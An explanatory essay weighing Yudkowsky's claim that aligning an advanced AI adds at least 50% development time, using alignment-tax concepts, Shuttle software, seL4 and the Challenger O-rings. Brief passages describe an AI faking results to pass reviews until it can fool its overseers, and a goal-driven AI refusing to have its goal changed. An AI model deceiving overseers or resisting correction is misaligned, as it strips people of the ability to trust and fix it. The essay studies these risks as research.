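# How Much Extra Safety Work an Aligned AI Project Needs

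## What is a careful AI project being compared with?

Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, disagree about how much extra work it will take to build a very advanced AI safely. Some expect a few sensible precautions to be enough, with most of the work unchanged. Others expect safety to change nearly every stage of the work and make the project take much longer. The answer matters most when several groups are building such systems at once, because a less careful group may finish first.

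Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher and writer on AI, compared a careful project with one that cuts every corner in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (2017), published on the explanatory website Arbital. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI able to work across many fields.) He argued that the careful project would take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less.

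### Aligned AI, orthogonality and task-directed AI

An aligned AI tries to do what its operators intend, including in situations where nobody has tested it. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who formerly ran OpenAI's language model alignment team, explained why the AI's aim matters on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP, using the example of an employee who cares only about good performance reviews. Such an employee can do a lot of useful work. If he fakes some numbers to pass a weekly review, his employer can start judging him over a month, which is long enough for the faking to come to light. He then stops faking, but he still cares only about reviews. Christiano worries that AI systems like this would stay useful, with each visible fault fixed in turn, until they could fool their overseers in a way that nobody could reverse. Good behaviour under review is some evidence of alignment, but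 an AI that only wants good reviews would behave well too.

The usual reason for not relying on a sufficiently intelligent AI to develop good intentions by itself is the orthogonality thesis, the claim that high intelligence can go together with almost any goal. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with formalising it. Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis* argues for it by imagining that aliens promise a million dollars of new wealth for every paperclip a person makes. Nobody would be baffled by this offer, because how many paperclips a plan would yield, and which plan would yield more, are ordinary factual questions. A mind that wanted paperclips for their own sake would have to answer the same questions and could answer them just as well. In the weak form of the thesis, such a mind is possible. In the strong form, it also needs no special complication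 or defect to work, beyond whatever difficulty the goal itself presents.

Such a mind would not correct its own goal either, so builders who give an AI the wrong goal cannot count on its intelligence to fix their mistake. Yudkowsky imagines offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses it because he foresees the murders and does not want them. An AI that wants to make paperclips would likewise refuse to have its goal changed, because the change would lead to fewer paperclips.

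The orthogonality thesis is easy to overstate. Yudkowsky restricts it to what is possible somewhere in the space of designs. It need not hold for every architecture, and it implies nothing about what researchers would want to build. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that the name leads people to hear "uncorrelated", and so to slide from "an intelligent AI could have bad goals" to "an intelligent AI will very probably have them". The objection is sound, and it limits how far the thesis can support an argument about time. Orthogonality gives a reason to think that alignment is separate work, but no estimate of how much work. The thesis also concerns designing a mind from scratch, whereas developers now train one on data. Which goals training tends to produce is a separate, empirical question.

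The AI in this dispute can be task-directed, meaning that it carries out limited tasks from its operators and can finish each with a bounded amount of effort. Such an AI need not fully understand everything people value. An autonomous AI instead pursues long-term goals in the world on its own judgement. Bostrom calls the task-directed AI a "genie" and the autonomous one a "sovereign". An "oracle", which only answers questions, also counts as task-directed.

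A task-directed AI is probably easier to make safe than an autonomous one. It can ask its operators questions before and during the work. It needs only as much power as its tasks require, so its builders can try to limit its abilities to that level, whereas an autonomous AI would presumably improve itself as far as it could. Its operators also have less to specify. An instruction like "cure cancer without killing patients or causing other harm" is hard to make precise, but probably less hard than a full account of right and wrong. However, the AI still has to recognise that an instruction is ambiguous before it can ask about it, and its operators face a constant temptation to misuse a powerful tool.

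### The 2017 proposition

Yudkowsky compares a responsible AI project with one that cuts all possible corners. The responsible project hurries where it can, stays careful enough to keep its probability of success above 25%, and ends with an aligned advanced AI. The other project ends with an unaligned superintelligence of unlimited scope. Both have the same ideas and discoveries about making AI capable, and similar computing resources. According to Yudkowsky, the responsible project ordinarily needs at least 50% more serial time, or two years more, whichever is less. Serial time is calendar time from start to finish, which adding people or computers does not necessarily shorten.

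If the corner-cutting project takes *T* years, the shortest delay that would make the proposition true is *T*/2 years when *T* is less than 4, and 2 years otherwise.

| Corner-cutting project takes | Half of that | Least delay for the careful project | Careful project takes at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6 months | 6 months | 1.5 years |
| 3 years | 18 months | 18 months | 4.5 years |
| 4 years | 2 years | 2 years | 6 years |
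| 10 years | 5 years | 2 years | 12 years |

The claim is that the delay would be at least half the length of the corner-cutting project if that project takes less than four years, and at least two years if it takes longer. Two years is only 20% of a ten-year project, so a person who expects advanced AI to take a long time can accept the claim and still regard safety as a modest part of the work. If AI systems did most of the research and the corner-cutting project took four months, a two-month delay would be enough to make Yudkowsky right, and it could still decide which project finishes first.

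The standard for "careful" is low enough that a project with a 30% chance of success meets it, even though it will more likely fail than succeed. The proposition is about the extra time needed for a one-in-four chance. A 90% chance should take longer, but Yudkowsky does not estimate how much longer.

The two projects also end at different levels of capability, which favours the careful one. It can stop once its task-directed AI is capable enough for its tasks, while the corner-cutting project, as Yudkowsky defines it, continues to unlimited superintelligence. If the last stretch of capability is slow, the careful project saves time by skipping it, which offsets time spent on safety. The saving is small if that stretch is quick because the AI is by then improving itself.

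The comparison also depends on what the projects know at the start. Yudkowsky's formal definition gives both projects the same discoveries about capabilities only, but his restatement at the end of the page gives them the same ideas and methods in general. The difference is considerable, because a project that starts before anyone has worked out a good alignment method has to discover one itself, and that work adds to the project's time. A project that starts later has to apply the existing method.

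Yudkowsky was writing for people who seemed to accept the orthogonality thesis but mostly disbelieved that an aligned AI would take significantly longer to build. He assumes that the thesis is true and that alignment has no trivial solution. He grants that if somebody could easily write down a decision rule fit for an unlimited superintelligence, there would be much less need for many burdensome development practices. He does not assume that alignment is a deep problem, and argues that it could be easy in theory and still take 50% more time in practice, as tends to happen when new software has to work the first time it runs under conditions that nobody could fully test.

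Yudkowsky bases the 50% figure on comparisons with other industries and on a list of precautions he expects a careful project to need. No one has run the two projects side by side, so the figure is a judgement. He calls it "an extremely probable and normal working premise", admits he has trouble imagining the objection to it, and ends by asking what he is missing.

### What "minimal precautions" can mean

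He may have been partly missing an ambiguity in the phrase "minimal precautions." Someone who doubts the proposition is likely to say that a project should take minimal precautions and get on with the work. But the phrase has at least three meanings, and the proposition bears on each differently.

The baseline can be the work a corner-cutting project would do anyway. Even a developer with no interest in safety will test and debug a system so that it runs and follows instructions well enough to be useful. This work is the *corner-cutter's minimum*, the baseline in the 2017 proposition.

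It can also mean the measures that take little extra work and are already in common use, such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers, restricting what it will help with, and testing it before release. This *customary minimum* changes as the industry's habits change. Yudkowsky's comparison doesn't use it, although it is probably what most people picture when they hear the phrase.

It can also mean the smallest set of measures that would in fact be enough. Almost everyone accepts this *sufficient minimum*, because rejecting it means asking for precautions that make no difference. But its contents may become known only afterwards. Suppose an AI goes wrong, and it turns out that cutting its internet connection would have prevented the harm, so that measure would have been sufficient. Beforehand, the connection was one of a dozen things that might have mattered, and a project that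 wanted to be safe would have had to deal with several of the others too.

Suppose an engineer whose project is about to use a task-directed AI to design industrial enzymes says that minimal precautions are enough. She means the least that will keep the AI safe, which is more than the customary feedback training and round of tests, because the work will put the AI in situations that the tests did not cover. She has not said whether the project will take 50% longer.

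Yudkowsky holds that whoever survives the problem will have arrived with a list of precautions, some of them burdensome, and will have been right not to rely on the "minimum necessary". This makes sense if he means that a project can't know in advance which precautions will turn out to matter, since a minimum known to be sufficient would by definition be enough. His 50% is the gap between the minimum a corner-cutter would do and what a project must do in advance, without that knowledge, to have better than one chance in four. A critic can argue that the gap is smaller, either because corner-cutters will have to do much of the safety work for their own reasons or because builders can learn early which precautions matter and drop the rest.

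### The alignment tax

Researchers often call this extra cost an "alignment tax" or "safety tax". *Alignment tax*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's reference wiki, defines it as the additional cost of making AI aligned, relative to unaligned AI. The cost can include developers' time, computing power and lost performance as well as money. The tax could range from zero, where nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned version, to a maximum where alignment removes everything that made the system useful. Most researchers expect it to fall in between. "Safety overhead" is a broader term for all the time, money and labour that safety measures require and the performance they take away. It includes measures that don't affect a system's goals, such as guarding it against theft.

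Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax* lists an August 2019 talk by Christiano as the earliest known use. Christiano attributed the idea to Yudkowsky, but Yudkowsky had written about development time, while the passage Wiktionary quotes from Christiano describes a tension between an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants and an AI that is competent, with the tax as the gap between them. Much of the later usage follows Christiano, and Wiktionary's definition covers only a reduction in an AI's capabilities. A researcher can therefore report a small alignment tax, meaning that a model lost few points on its tests, without showing whether the 2017 proposition about development time is true.

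Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, separated the main burdens that alignment adds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a post from around the time ChatGPT was released.

A *performance tax* is a loss of ability compared with an unaligned baseline. Leike proposes measuring it by how much extra computation the aligned model needs, when it is used, to match the baseline's performance. If the model must always produce two answers and keep the better one, it uses twice the computation, so the tax is 100%. If it needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks and one on the rest, it averages 1.3 answers per task, so the tax is 30%. (Leike's post gives 40%, which doesn't subtract the one answer those tasks would have needed anyway.)

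The tax can be negative. When OpenAI trained the first InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3 adjusted to follow instructions, scores fell on some tests of question answering and translation, though mixing the original training data back in recovered most of the loss. People comparing answers still preferred InstructGPT by a wide margin, and they favoured even a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) over the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. A developer indifferent to safety would adopt a measure with a negative tax to please customers, so it is part of the minimum that a corner-cutting project would do anyway and cannot add to the delay that Yudkowsky predicts. Leike cautions that this comparison leaves out content restrictions and similar safeguards, which may carry a tax when a model refuses legitimate requests.

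A *development tax* is the effort and expense of aligning the model, including researchers' time, computing, and pay for the people who rate answers. Leike roughly guesses that for InstructGPT it was 5 to 20% of what GPT-3 cost to develop. Most of that did not depend on the model's size, so the same work on a model ten times larger would have been a smaller share of the development cost. He adds that one could count the whole alignment research community's work as part of the development tax on AGI. The 2017 proposition assigns the two projects their starting stock of ideas but leaves the same accounting question open.

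A *time-to-deployment tax* is the calendar time between having a trained but unaligned model and having a sufficiently aligned one. This is closest to what Yudkowsky meant, although he measured from the start of the project. The steps run largely in sequence: collect prompts and example answers, train on them, collect comparisons between answers, train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, train the first model against those predictions, and have people evaluate the result. OpenAI took about nine months to do this for GPT-3, but by the time of the post, with data and code to reuse, it took about three.

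Under the 2017 threshold, a nine-month delay would satisfy the proposition for any corner-cutting project of up to eighteen months, because the delay would be at least half the project's length. A three-month delay would satisfy it only for projects of up to six months. Leike warns against extrapolating the fall from nine months to three, even though it seems to support the view that alignment adds little time. He argues that the same techniques will at some point stop working on more capable models, particularly once the models do tasks that people struggle to evaluate, and that developers will then need methods whose infrastructure was still being built when he wrote. The three months also produced a model that follows instructions well, but "aligned" in Yudkowsky's proposition means meeting a harder standard, which is that the model would go on trying to do what its operators intend in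 situations far from its training.

The three taxes can turn into one another. A project can absorb a development tax without delay by adding staff and computers, but only where the work can be done in parallel. A performance tax becomes a delay when a careful project keeps its AI from improving itself and programmers have to build by hand the improvements the AI would otherwise have made.

Christiano distinguishes two responses to an alignment tax. One is to get developers to accept it, by persuading them individually or helping groups of them coordinate. The other is to reduce it, by prioritizing work on the kinds of algorithm that already have an aligned version with an acceptable tax, or by making existing algorithms easier to align. A smaller tax also requires less persuasion. But persuasion has limits. Leike thinks that companies in a highly competitive market cannot afford a significant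 tax unless somebody enforces alignment standards on all of them, and Christiano told Filan that he expects developers who are asked to hold back to answer that someone else would go ahead and do worse.

Delay from safety work is especially hard to make up, since money can recover only some of the time. Either the rivals must wait too, or the careful project must start with a lead, meaning the time by which it is ahead of its nearest rival. *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn*, a later strategy post that also holds that alignment adds significant development time, favors a lead. It says the world needs a highly safety-conscious group that can hope to reach AGI more than a year before the others. By Yudkowsky's arithmetic, a one-year lead would cover the smallest delay he predicts only if the corner-cutting project would take two years or less.

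## How much does safety add to the cost of other engineering projects?

Yudkowsky's comparison with other industries starts from six demands that people make of the things engineers build, which he lists on Arbital. To the best of his knowledge, a strong version of any one of them normally adds at least 50% to development time, compared with a minimal version:

- safety of any kind
- reliable behaviour in new situations that allow one attempt and that nobody can test in advance, such as the launch of a space probe
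- reliable behaviour under strong forces, such as those on a rocket
- dependable avoidance of a single catastrophic failure, such as a nuclear meltdown
- resistance to strong optimisation pressure, meaning a search that can push the system onto unusual paths its designers never considered, as when an attacker hunts for a way in
- conformity with complicated details of what a user wants

A task-directed AI doing important work would face most of these demands. Yudkowsky doesn't sum the percentages because he thinks one demand is usually enough to add 50%.

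He names five ways in which strong demands create work. Engineers have to build extra modules, enforce some properties throughout the system and add many small local features. They need a longer back-and-forth with users to match a complicated target. Each change needs approval from more people. Testing takes longer and is more thorough, for both the parts and the whole system. Engineers must also reject quick solutions that would be fine if a failure didn't matter.

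Most of his analogies come without measurements. He guesses, for example, that operating on a person takes surgeons at least 50% longer than an equally complex operation on a large plant would if one in ten plants were allowed to die, but nobody has timed this. The evidence from software is better because several careful projects have published what they spent.

### Space Shuttle flight software

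Yudkowsky says that NASA wrote almost bug-free code for some projects at 100 times the usual cost per line. The Space Shuttle's flight software is a good test of this claim, because it controlled the engines, steering and landing, and its record is public. According to the National Research Council's *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996), about 275 people supported 420,000 lines of flight code and another 1.4 million lines used to build and test it.

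The Shuttle's software was very reliable. Figures published by the National Academies Press show that the contractor, IBM, found about 98% of errors before first releasing each version. From 1981 to the early 1990s, people reported 16 errors in released versions that could have destroyed the Shuttle or killed its crew. Eight were in code that flew, but no crew ever encountered them. Twelve less serious errors occurred in flight, and three of them threatened the mission. The count of 16 may understate the software's reliability. Orr (2015) points out that NASA released some versions for laboratory tests and crew training before verification was complete, and that most of the potentially fatal errors found in those versions posed no risk to a crew.

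The reliability of the Space Shuttle's software was expensive, but it is hard to say how much of the expense was for safety. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) put the total cost of development and checking at about $100 million a year. *Writing the Right Stuff, in the 21st Century* quotes a budget of $35 million a year for the group that wrote the on-board software. Both figures include work that any project would have needed, and nobody built a version with less attention to safety for comparison.

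The claim about cost per line is also hard to confirm. NASA had spent about $200 million on the software by the first flight in 1981, according to *Computers in Spaceflight*, a history of NASA's computing. Dividing that by the 420,000 lines of flight code in use in the 1990s gives about $480 a line, or about $110 if the supporting code is included. Ordinary code would have had to cost between $1 and $5 a line for NASA's to be 100 times as expensive. The calculation is rough because the software changed a great deal after 1981. Much of the money also paid for changes of plan. NASA had expected to spend only $20 million, and the history attributes the overrun to more than 2,000 changes to the requirements.

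NASA did pay separately for one safety measure. It spent $3.2 million a year, about 3% of the total, on outside contractors who checked the software independently. The Shuttle program office wanted to drop these checks because it thought they reduced risk too little to justify their cost. The National Research Council's committee disagreed and concluded that the process was inadequate without them. A necessary precaution can therefore be cheap, although this one was cheap partly because IBM and the other developers already did so much checking themselves.

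The Shuttle's spare computers show that a precaution can take years to develop and still reduce performance only slightly. Four computers ran identical software during launch and landing and constantly compared results, so that a faulty computer could be shut out. A fifth ran different software in case an error affected all four at once. Engineers needed several years in the early 1970s to work out how to keep the computers in step, but the finished software for managing them used only 5 or 6% of each processor's capacity. In Leike's terms, the development tax was high and the performance tax was low. It is unclear how much this work delayed the Shuttle, because the first flight was still years away and other teams were building the rest of the vehicle.

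Later changes to the software provide clearer evidence about delay. SLDinfo's *Two Aerospace Eras Cross* reports that a change was typically tested for nine months in simulators and then six months in a NASA laboratory before it could be used in flight. If a careless team would have tested for only three months, the additional testing took a year. That would be a delay of at least 50% for any change the careless team could finish within two years.

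NASA released new software more often than these delays suggest. The National Research Council found that a major release took up to 28 months to develop, but NASA produced about one a year because teams worked on several releases at once. Extra staff made this overlap possible but didn't shorten the wait for any particular release. An AI project could do the same only if it could start work on a new version before it knew how the previous one had turned out.

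### The seL4 kernel

The seL4 microkernel, which Yudkowsky does not mention, allows a cleaner comparison because its developers recorded the work of writing it separately from the work of proving it correct. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that controls what all the other programs can do. Researchers proved mathematically that seL4's code does what its specification says.

Klein and colleagues, in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (2014), report that designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years and proving it correct took 20.5. About nine of those 20.5 went into general tools and methods, much of which a later project could reuse. They expect that a similar proof for a new kernel would take 6 person-years, or 8 including designing and writing the kernel. A standard formula for estimating software effort gives 4 person-years for a kernel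 of this size without a correctness proof.

| Project with a proof | Baseline without one | Extra labour |
|---|---|---|
| seL4 as built, 22.7 person-years | seL4's own design and coding, 2.2 | 930% |
| seL4 as built, 22.7 | Conventional estimate, 4 | 470% |
| A similar kernel today, about 8 | seL4's own design and coding, 2.2 | 260% |
| A similar kernel today, about 8 | Conventional estimate, 4 | 100% |

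Even the lowest figure is twice Yudkowsky's 50%. But these are increases in labour, and the project did not take ten times as long. The kernel and its proof took a little over four years, from April 2005 to July 2009, because the two teams worked in parallel. From the project's timeline, the code appears to have been complete by about November 2007, 31 months after the start. Finishing the proof took another 20 months, which lengthened the project by about 65%.

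The extra labour uncovered 144 bugs in the C code, the version of the kernel that computers actually run, beyond the 16 already found through testing and ordinary use. The verified kernel was somewhat slower, needing 227 processor cycles to pass a message between programs, 21% more than the 188 needed by the team's best unverified version. This was still close to the fastest comparable kernels. The seL4 project had aimed for a performance loss of no more than 10% against the best kernels of the time. According to its website, it met this goal and eventually became faster than related kernels.

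The loss was much larger for interrupts, the signals a device sends when it needs the processor to respond. The kernel could guarantee a response within 481 microseconds. Klein and colleagues thought they could have reduced this to about 60 if they had not needed a proof, but the changes would have taken a lot of work to verify, so they accepted the slower response for the sake of safety.

Certification can cost more. Klein and colleagues quote an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 a line for software that meets the second-highest level of the Common Criteria, an international standard for computer security. seL4 cost $362 a line, including the proof, and they consider its assurance higher than the top level requires. A rule of thumb is weak evidence, but the gap suggests that the cost of certification is a poor measure of how much work safety takes. Some of the money probably goes on documents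 and procedures that prevent few failures.

Aviation software must also pass strict certification, but its designers can limit the cost. They can run flight-critical code on the same processor as ordinary code if the two are isolated well enough that a fault in the ordinary code can't affect the critical code. Then only the critical code and whatever isolates it need the most expensive certification.

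### OpenBSD and the cost of doing less

A careful project can also save time by building less. In *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a dialogue Yudkowsky wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a security expert called Coral says the security-focused operating system OpenBSD "can't do a tenth" of what Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, can do. She explains that OpenBSD's developers can't review that much code with the same care.

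The figure of a tenth comes from a fictional character and isn't based on a count of features. On Arbital, Yudkowsky guesses that OpenBSD's developers probably spend a lot more than 50% extra time on each feature. If both figures are roughly right, OpenBSD is an awkward example for him, because a project that takes 50% longer on each feature but builds a third fewer features finishes at the same time as its rival. A careful project building a task-directed AI could recover some of its lost time in the same way, by leaving out things that its tasks don't require, but a rival's product might be more attractive because it does more.

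### Optimistic forecasts

Yudkowsky suspects that people who expect a short delay are making a common planning mistake. He recalls an old experiment in which students forecast how their work would go in an average case and in a reasonable best case. The two sets of forecasts were indistinguishable, and the actual results were usually slightly worse than the students' worst case. He gives no figures or sample size, so his account doesn't show how large the errors were.

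He sees the same mistake in the history of AI, where a supervisor supposedly assigned computer vision to two undergraduates as a summer project, but it proved far harder. Because most surprises will be unpleasant, he advises planners to correct for the bias by lengthening their estimates before anyone identifies a specific delay.

This is good advice for estimating how long a project will take. It is less useful for comparing two projects, because the corner-cutting project will probably overrun too. Suppose managers plan 24 months for the corner-cutting project and 28 for the careful one, which is 17% longer. If both projects take 50% longer than planned, they finish after 36 and 42 months, and the careful one still takes 17% longer. The overruns support Yudkowsky only if people underestimate safety work more than they underestimate everything else. For the careful project to take 50% longer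 than the other, its four planned months of safety work would have to grow to 18 while the rest of the work grew from 24 months to 36.

Developers may underestimate safety work by more than they underestimate the rest of an AI project, because they have more experience of making AI systems capable than of making them safe in untested situations, and people tend to be worse at estimating unfamiliar work. The experiment with the students doesn't show this, and neither does the Shuttle's tenfold overrun, since nobody separated the safety work from the rest.

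### How much delay do the comparisons support?

Yudkowsky chose projects in which a failure would be disastrous, so his list is not a random sample. seL4 is also an extreme case, because few software projects attempt a complete proof. Coral herself accepts that releasing software and fixing bugs as they appear is sensible for many products. If the list had included a typical phone app, safety would have added much less on average. Yudkowsky can reply that an advanced AI is more like a rocket, since a serious failure might be impossible to reverse. This defence is reasonable for anyone who accepts his view of the danger, but there is less reason to accept the comparison if most failures of a task-directed AI would be small and easy to correct.

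The standards also differ, because NASA wanted the Shuttle's software to work on practically every flight, whereas Yudkowsky's careful project needs only a better than one-in-four chance of success. Yudkowsky seems to think this lower standard would not save much work. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), a transcript of a discussion with several critics, he doubts that anyone could get a superintelligence to a 90% chance of working but be unable to reach 99.99999% with a little more effort. On this view, the chance of success depends mostly on whether the project's whole approach is right. A project with a 30% chance would still have to do nearly all of the work and might then discover that its approach was wrong. This is plausible for a completely new kind of system, but he offers no evidence for it.

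In the same discussion, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt objected to comparisons with Mars rovers because the rovers' designers could count on an unusually restricted environment. "Space is really nice, because there's not that much stuff," he said. Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI replied that this was why a superintelligence would need a lot more work, and Steinhardt agreed. Yudkowsky had already called the space comparisons "intuition pumps" for people who had never seen what such projects involve. He thought AI would be harder because it could modify itself and because superintelligence would change conditions that had never varied during testing. These differences between AI and space projects make the delay harder to estimate, but they don't favour the view that safety takes little extra work. A task-directed AI that can't modify itself would avoid part of the problem.

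Amber, the other speaker in the *Security Mindset* dialogue, asks whether good security practices might make a project so much cleaner that it finishes ahead of its careless competitors. Coral answers that any fast way of working carefully can be turned into an even faster way of working carelessly. The seL4 project offers evidence for both views. Its team wrote a prototype in the programming language Haskell, partly to make the proof easier, and this seems to have reduced the cost of building the kernel. Klein and colleagues therefore recommend the method even to projects that have no interest in proofs. But a corner-cutting project could write a prototype and skip the proof, so good methods can speed up both projects and still leave the careful one with extra work.

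The extra labour that safety requires depends on how much of the system has to meet the higher standard. If safety multiplies the labour on a fraction *f* of a system by *k*, total labour rises by *f* × (*k* − 1). For seL4's first proof, *k* was about 10. At that rate, a project would need about 45% more labour if a twentieth of its system had to meet the higher standard, and 900% more if all of it did.

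Yudkowsky has written as though the higher standard applies nearly everywhere. Coral insists that everything exposed to an attacker must be robust, along with everything it interacts with. But in the 2014 conversation, Yudkowsky was happy to put a well-understood statistical vision system inside a safe AI, and he worried most about the parts that choose actions or modify the AI itself. If a project can keep those parts small and separate, as aviation designers do with flight-critical code, its overhead could be fairly low. That may not be possible if one large network handles perception, planning and decisions.

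The seL4 figures give a rough idea of the resulting delays. The first proof took 20 months longer than the code. A repeat would need about 30% of the labour, so a team of the same size might take six months longer than the code. The code was ready after 31 months, but it took only 2.2 person-years of work, which two people working full-time could have done in about 13 months. The delay for a repeat is therefore about 20% of the 31-month baseline or 45% of the 13-month one, and the delay for a first attempt is about 65% or 150%.

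Yudkowsky's 50% is well within this range. A first attempt passes his test with either baseline, but a repeat fails with both, though only narrowly with the shorter one. The comparison therefore supports him most if the careful project has to invent its own safety methods. If it can use methods that already work, or if only a small part of its AI needs them, other industries give much less reason to expect a 50% delay.

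## Why not take only the precautions that are strictly necessary?

A project that knew which parts of its AI would fail could protect those and leave the rest alone, and its safety work would cost little. Yudkowsky argues that a project on a short schedule won't know this. His argument has three premises:

1. Builders who are short of time won't understand deeply how to build exactly the right AI, with no unnecessary parts and no hidden problems.
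2. Without that understanding, they can't tell beforehand which part will come close to failing.
3. A serious failure may be irreversible, so they can't find the weak part by waiting for it to break.

Yudkowsky concludes that the project must overengineer the whole system, making every part stronger than it probably needs to be. The list of precautions that would have been enough may turn out to be very short, but the project has to take every precaution that might belong on it. He also expects an unpleasant surprise among the precautions, such as one important idea that takes 500% more work than planned.

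His first example is Roman bridges. People can build things that work without fully understanding them, but the successful designs usually have a lot of strength to spare. Some Roman bridges have stood for two thousand years, probably longer than they needed to. Building a bridge that is only just strong enough takes better engineering. The example supports the first two premises better than the third, because we mostly see the bridges that survived, and Roman builders could learn from the ones that fell.

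### The O-rings

Yudkowsky's second example is the O-rings, the rubber seals in the joints of the Space Shuttle's booster rockets. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986) traced the loss of Challenger to the seals in one joint of the right-hand booster and found that no other element of the Shuttle contributed. Yudkowsky argues that nobody knew in advance to reinforce only this part.

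NASA's engineers knew more than this suggests. According to the Presidential Commission, a pressure test in 1977 showed that the joint opened slightly when the design required it to close. That October the NASA engineer Leon Ray called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable", and three months later he drafted a memo warning of hot gas leaks and "catastrophic failure". In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, warned his managers that a failure of the joint could kill people.

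These warnings support the view that builders can find the important precautions early. However, the Los Angeles Times' *NASA to Study 2,000 Safety-Critical Parts* (1986) reports that the joint was one of 748 components in "Criticality 1", a category for parts that had no backup and could destroy the Shuttle if they failed. NASA had waived the backup requirement for 617 of them. The National Research Council's *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988) explains that engineers drew up the list by working out each way a piece of hardware could fail, classing the item by the worst possible result, and writing a rationale for keeping it. The Council's committee thought these rationales mostly served to justify the existing design, and found little effort to remove the causes of failure.

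NASA therefore had the weak part on its list but hadn't singled it out from the others. It isn't clear how many of the others had also prompted worried memos, since the Commission's history covers only this joint. A better analysis would have helped NASA rank them. On the night before the launch, managers looked only at the temperatures of flights with heat-damaged O-rings and saw no pattern. A pattern appears when the undamaged flights are included. Damage occurred on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all four at 63°F or below. Challenger's joint was at 31°F, 22 degrees colder than on any earlier flight.

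### An illustration with ten parts

An invented example shows why it matters whether builders know which precautions are necessary. An AI has ten parts, and two of them will fail in use unless the builders protect them. The builders don't know which two, so they choose parts to protect at random. If they protect *k* parts, they protect the first weak part with probability *k*/10. If they do, they also protect the second with probability (*k* − 1)/9, so they protect both with probability *k*(*k* − 1)/90.

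| Parts protected | Chance of covering both weak parts |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2% |
| 5 | 22% |
| 6 | 33% |
| 8 | 62% |
| 9 | 80% |
| 10 | 100% |

Protecting five of the ten parts works less than a quarter of the time, because one unprotected weak part is enough to ruin the project, so a project that succeeds this way has been lucky. Success is certain only if the project protects all ten, even though eight of those protections turn out to be unnecessary.

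The 2017 proposition requires only a better than 25% chance of success, though, and protecting six parts is enough for that. By Yudkowsky's own standard, this project could leave the other four unprotected. If more parts were weak, it could leave fewer unprotected. With five weak parts among the ten, protecting eight would cover all the weak ones only 22% of the time, so the project would have to protect nine.

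These figures assume that protection always works. If each protection has a 90% chance of working, independently of the others, the chance of success falls from 100% to 81% with ten parts protected and from 62% to 50% with eight. The project is less safe however many parts it protects, but it has no reason to protect fewer.

The builders also choose without any information about which parts are weak. If they can identify one weak part and pick the other four at random, they succeed 44% of the time, twice as often as when they pick all five at random. If they can identify both weak parts, they need to protect only those two. Misleading information can be worse than none, for example if it leads them to guard against failures that are easy to imagine while the real weakness is elsewhere.

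The most important assumption is that the project gets no second try. If the project can survive one failure and then find and repair the weak part, protecting five parts is enough 78% of the time, because the project is lost only when both weak parts are among the five left unprotected. If it can do this twice, it doesn't need to protect anything in advance.

### High-reliability engineering

Engineers sometimes make things that must work on the first try. Steven Byrnes's *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* asks whether AI developers could copy their methods. Byrnes, an alignment researcher, spent 2015 to 2021 at an engineering firm where colleagues worked on missile guidance and on a sensor for the Parker Solar Probe, which flies through the Sun's outer atmosphere. He doesn't claim to be an expert on high-reliability work.

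He was answering Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's Head of Mission Alignment. In 2021 Achiam wrote on Twitter that adopting the safety practices of other engineering professions would be enough, and that rejecting them wholesale was "one of the dumbest mistakes" a group of otherwise very smart people had ever made. In 2022 he called for hundreds of pages of specification, setting out the behaviours and acceptable errors for each area where people use AI.

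In the practices Byrnes describes, engineers know exactly what a device should do and under what conditions. They model the performance of the whole device from the tolerances of its components, and the models firmly predict that it will work. They then compare large amounts of test data with the models. A device can pass a test and still give readings that nobody predicted, which means the engineers have missed something. They also check every step of the construction and study near misses. The solar probe's sensor worked the first time, although nobody could test it in the Sun's atmosphere beforehand.

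Byrnes doubts that anyone could write a specification of this kind for a very capable AI. A sensor has to report some quantity every few milliseconds, within a stated error, but an AI that founds and runs a company, as Jeff Bezos did with Amazon, has to do things nobody has thought of yet. When Bezos started Amazon in 1994, even he didn't know how to run a cloud computing business, because no such business existed.

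A specification could instead list what the AI must not do. Byrnes argues that a capable AI that obeys only the letter of the rules will find loopholes, however long the list, and that if its builders can make it obey the spirit of the rules, "Don't do bad things" will work as well as a 300-page list.

Byrnes nevertheless thinks that AI developers will need some version of these practices, which he calls the "bare minimum" for the task to be very difficult instead of hopeless. He expects the specification to describe the AI's motivation more than its actions, and admits that he doesn't know how to write it. So he and Achiam both want the standards of other engineering fields, but they disagree about whether writing a long specification would bring AI closer to those standards.

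If Byrnes is right, overengineering may not be enough. Extra strength lets a bridge carry a heavier load than its builders expected, but it won't necessarily protect the bridge from an earthquake. When a system will be used in conditions that differ in kind from any its builders tested, they need to understand it well enough to predict what it will do. A project without that understanding must either take the time to gain it or accept that its precautions may protect against the wrong things.

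His argument has less force against a task-directed AI, because his example is an AI that runs a company on its own for years. A commenter on his post suggested using high-reliability methods on AI with a narrow reach, such as a system that only proves theorems or writes software in a sealed environment. Its operators would then mainly need to guarantee that it stays inside. The enzyme-designing AI from earlier is an intermediate case, because nobody can specify the best enzyme in advance, but its operators can specify much of what the AI should not affect.

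### Reliability and robustness

A commenter on Byrnes's post proposed aiming for very high reliability on narrow tasks, such as a 99.99% success rate on certain kinds of hack in a single pass through a language model. He compared this to vehicle engineering, which makes cars safer without solving every problem that cars create.

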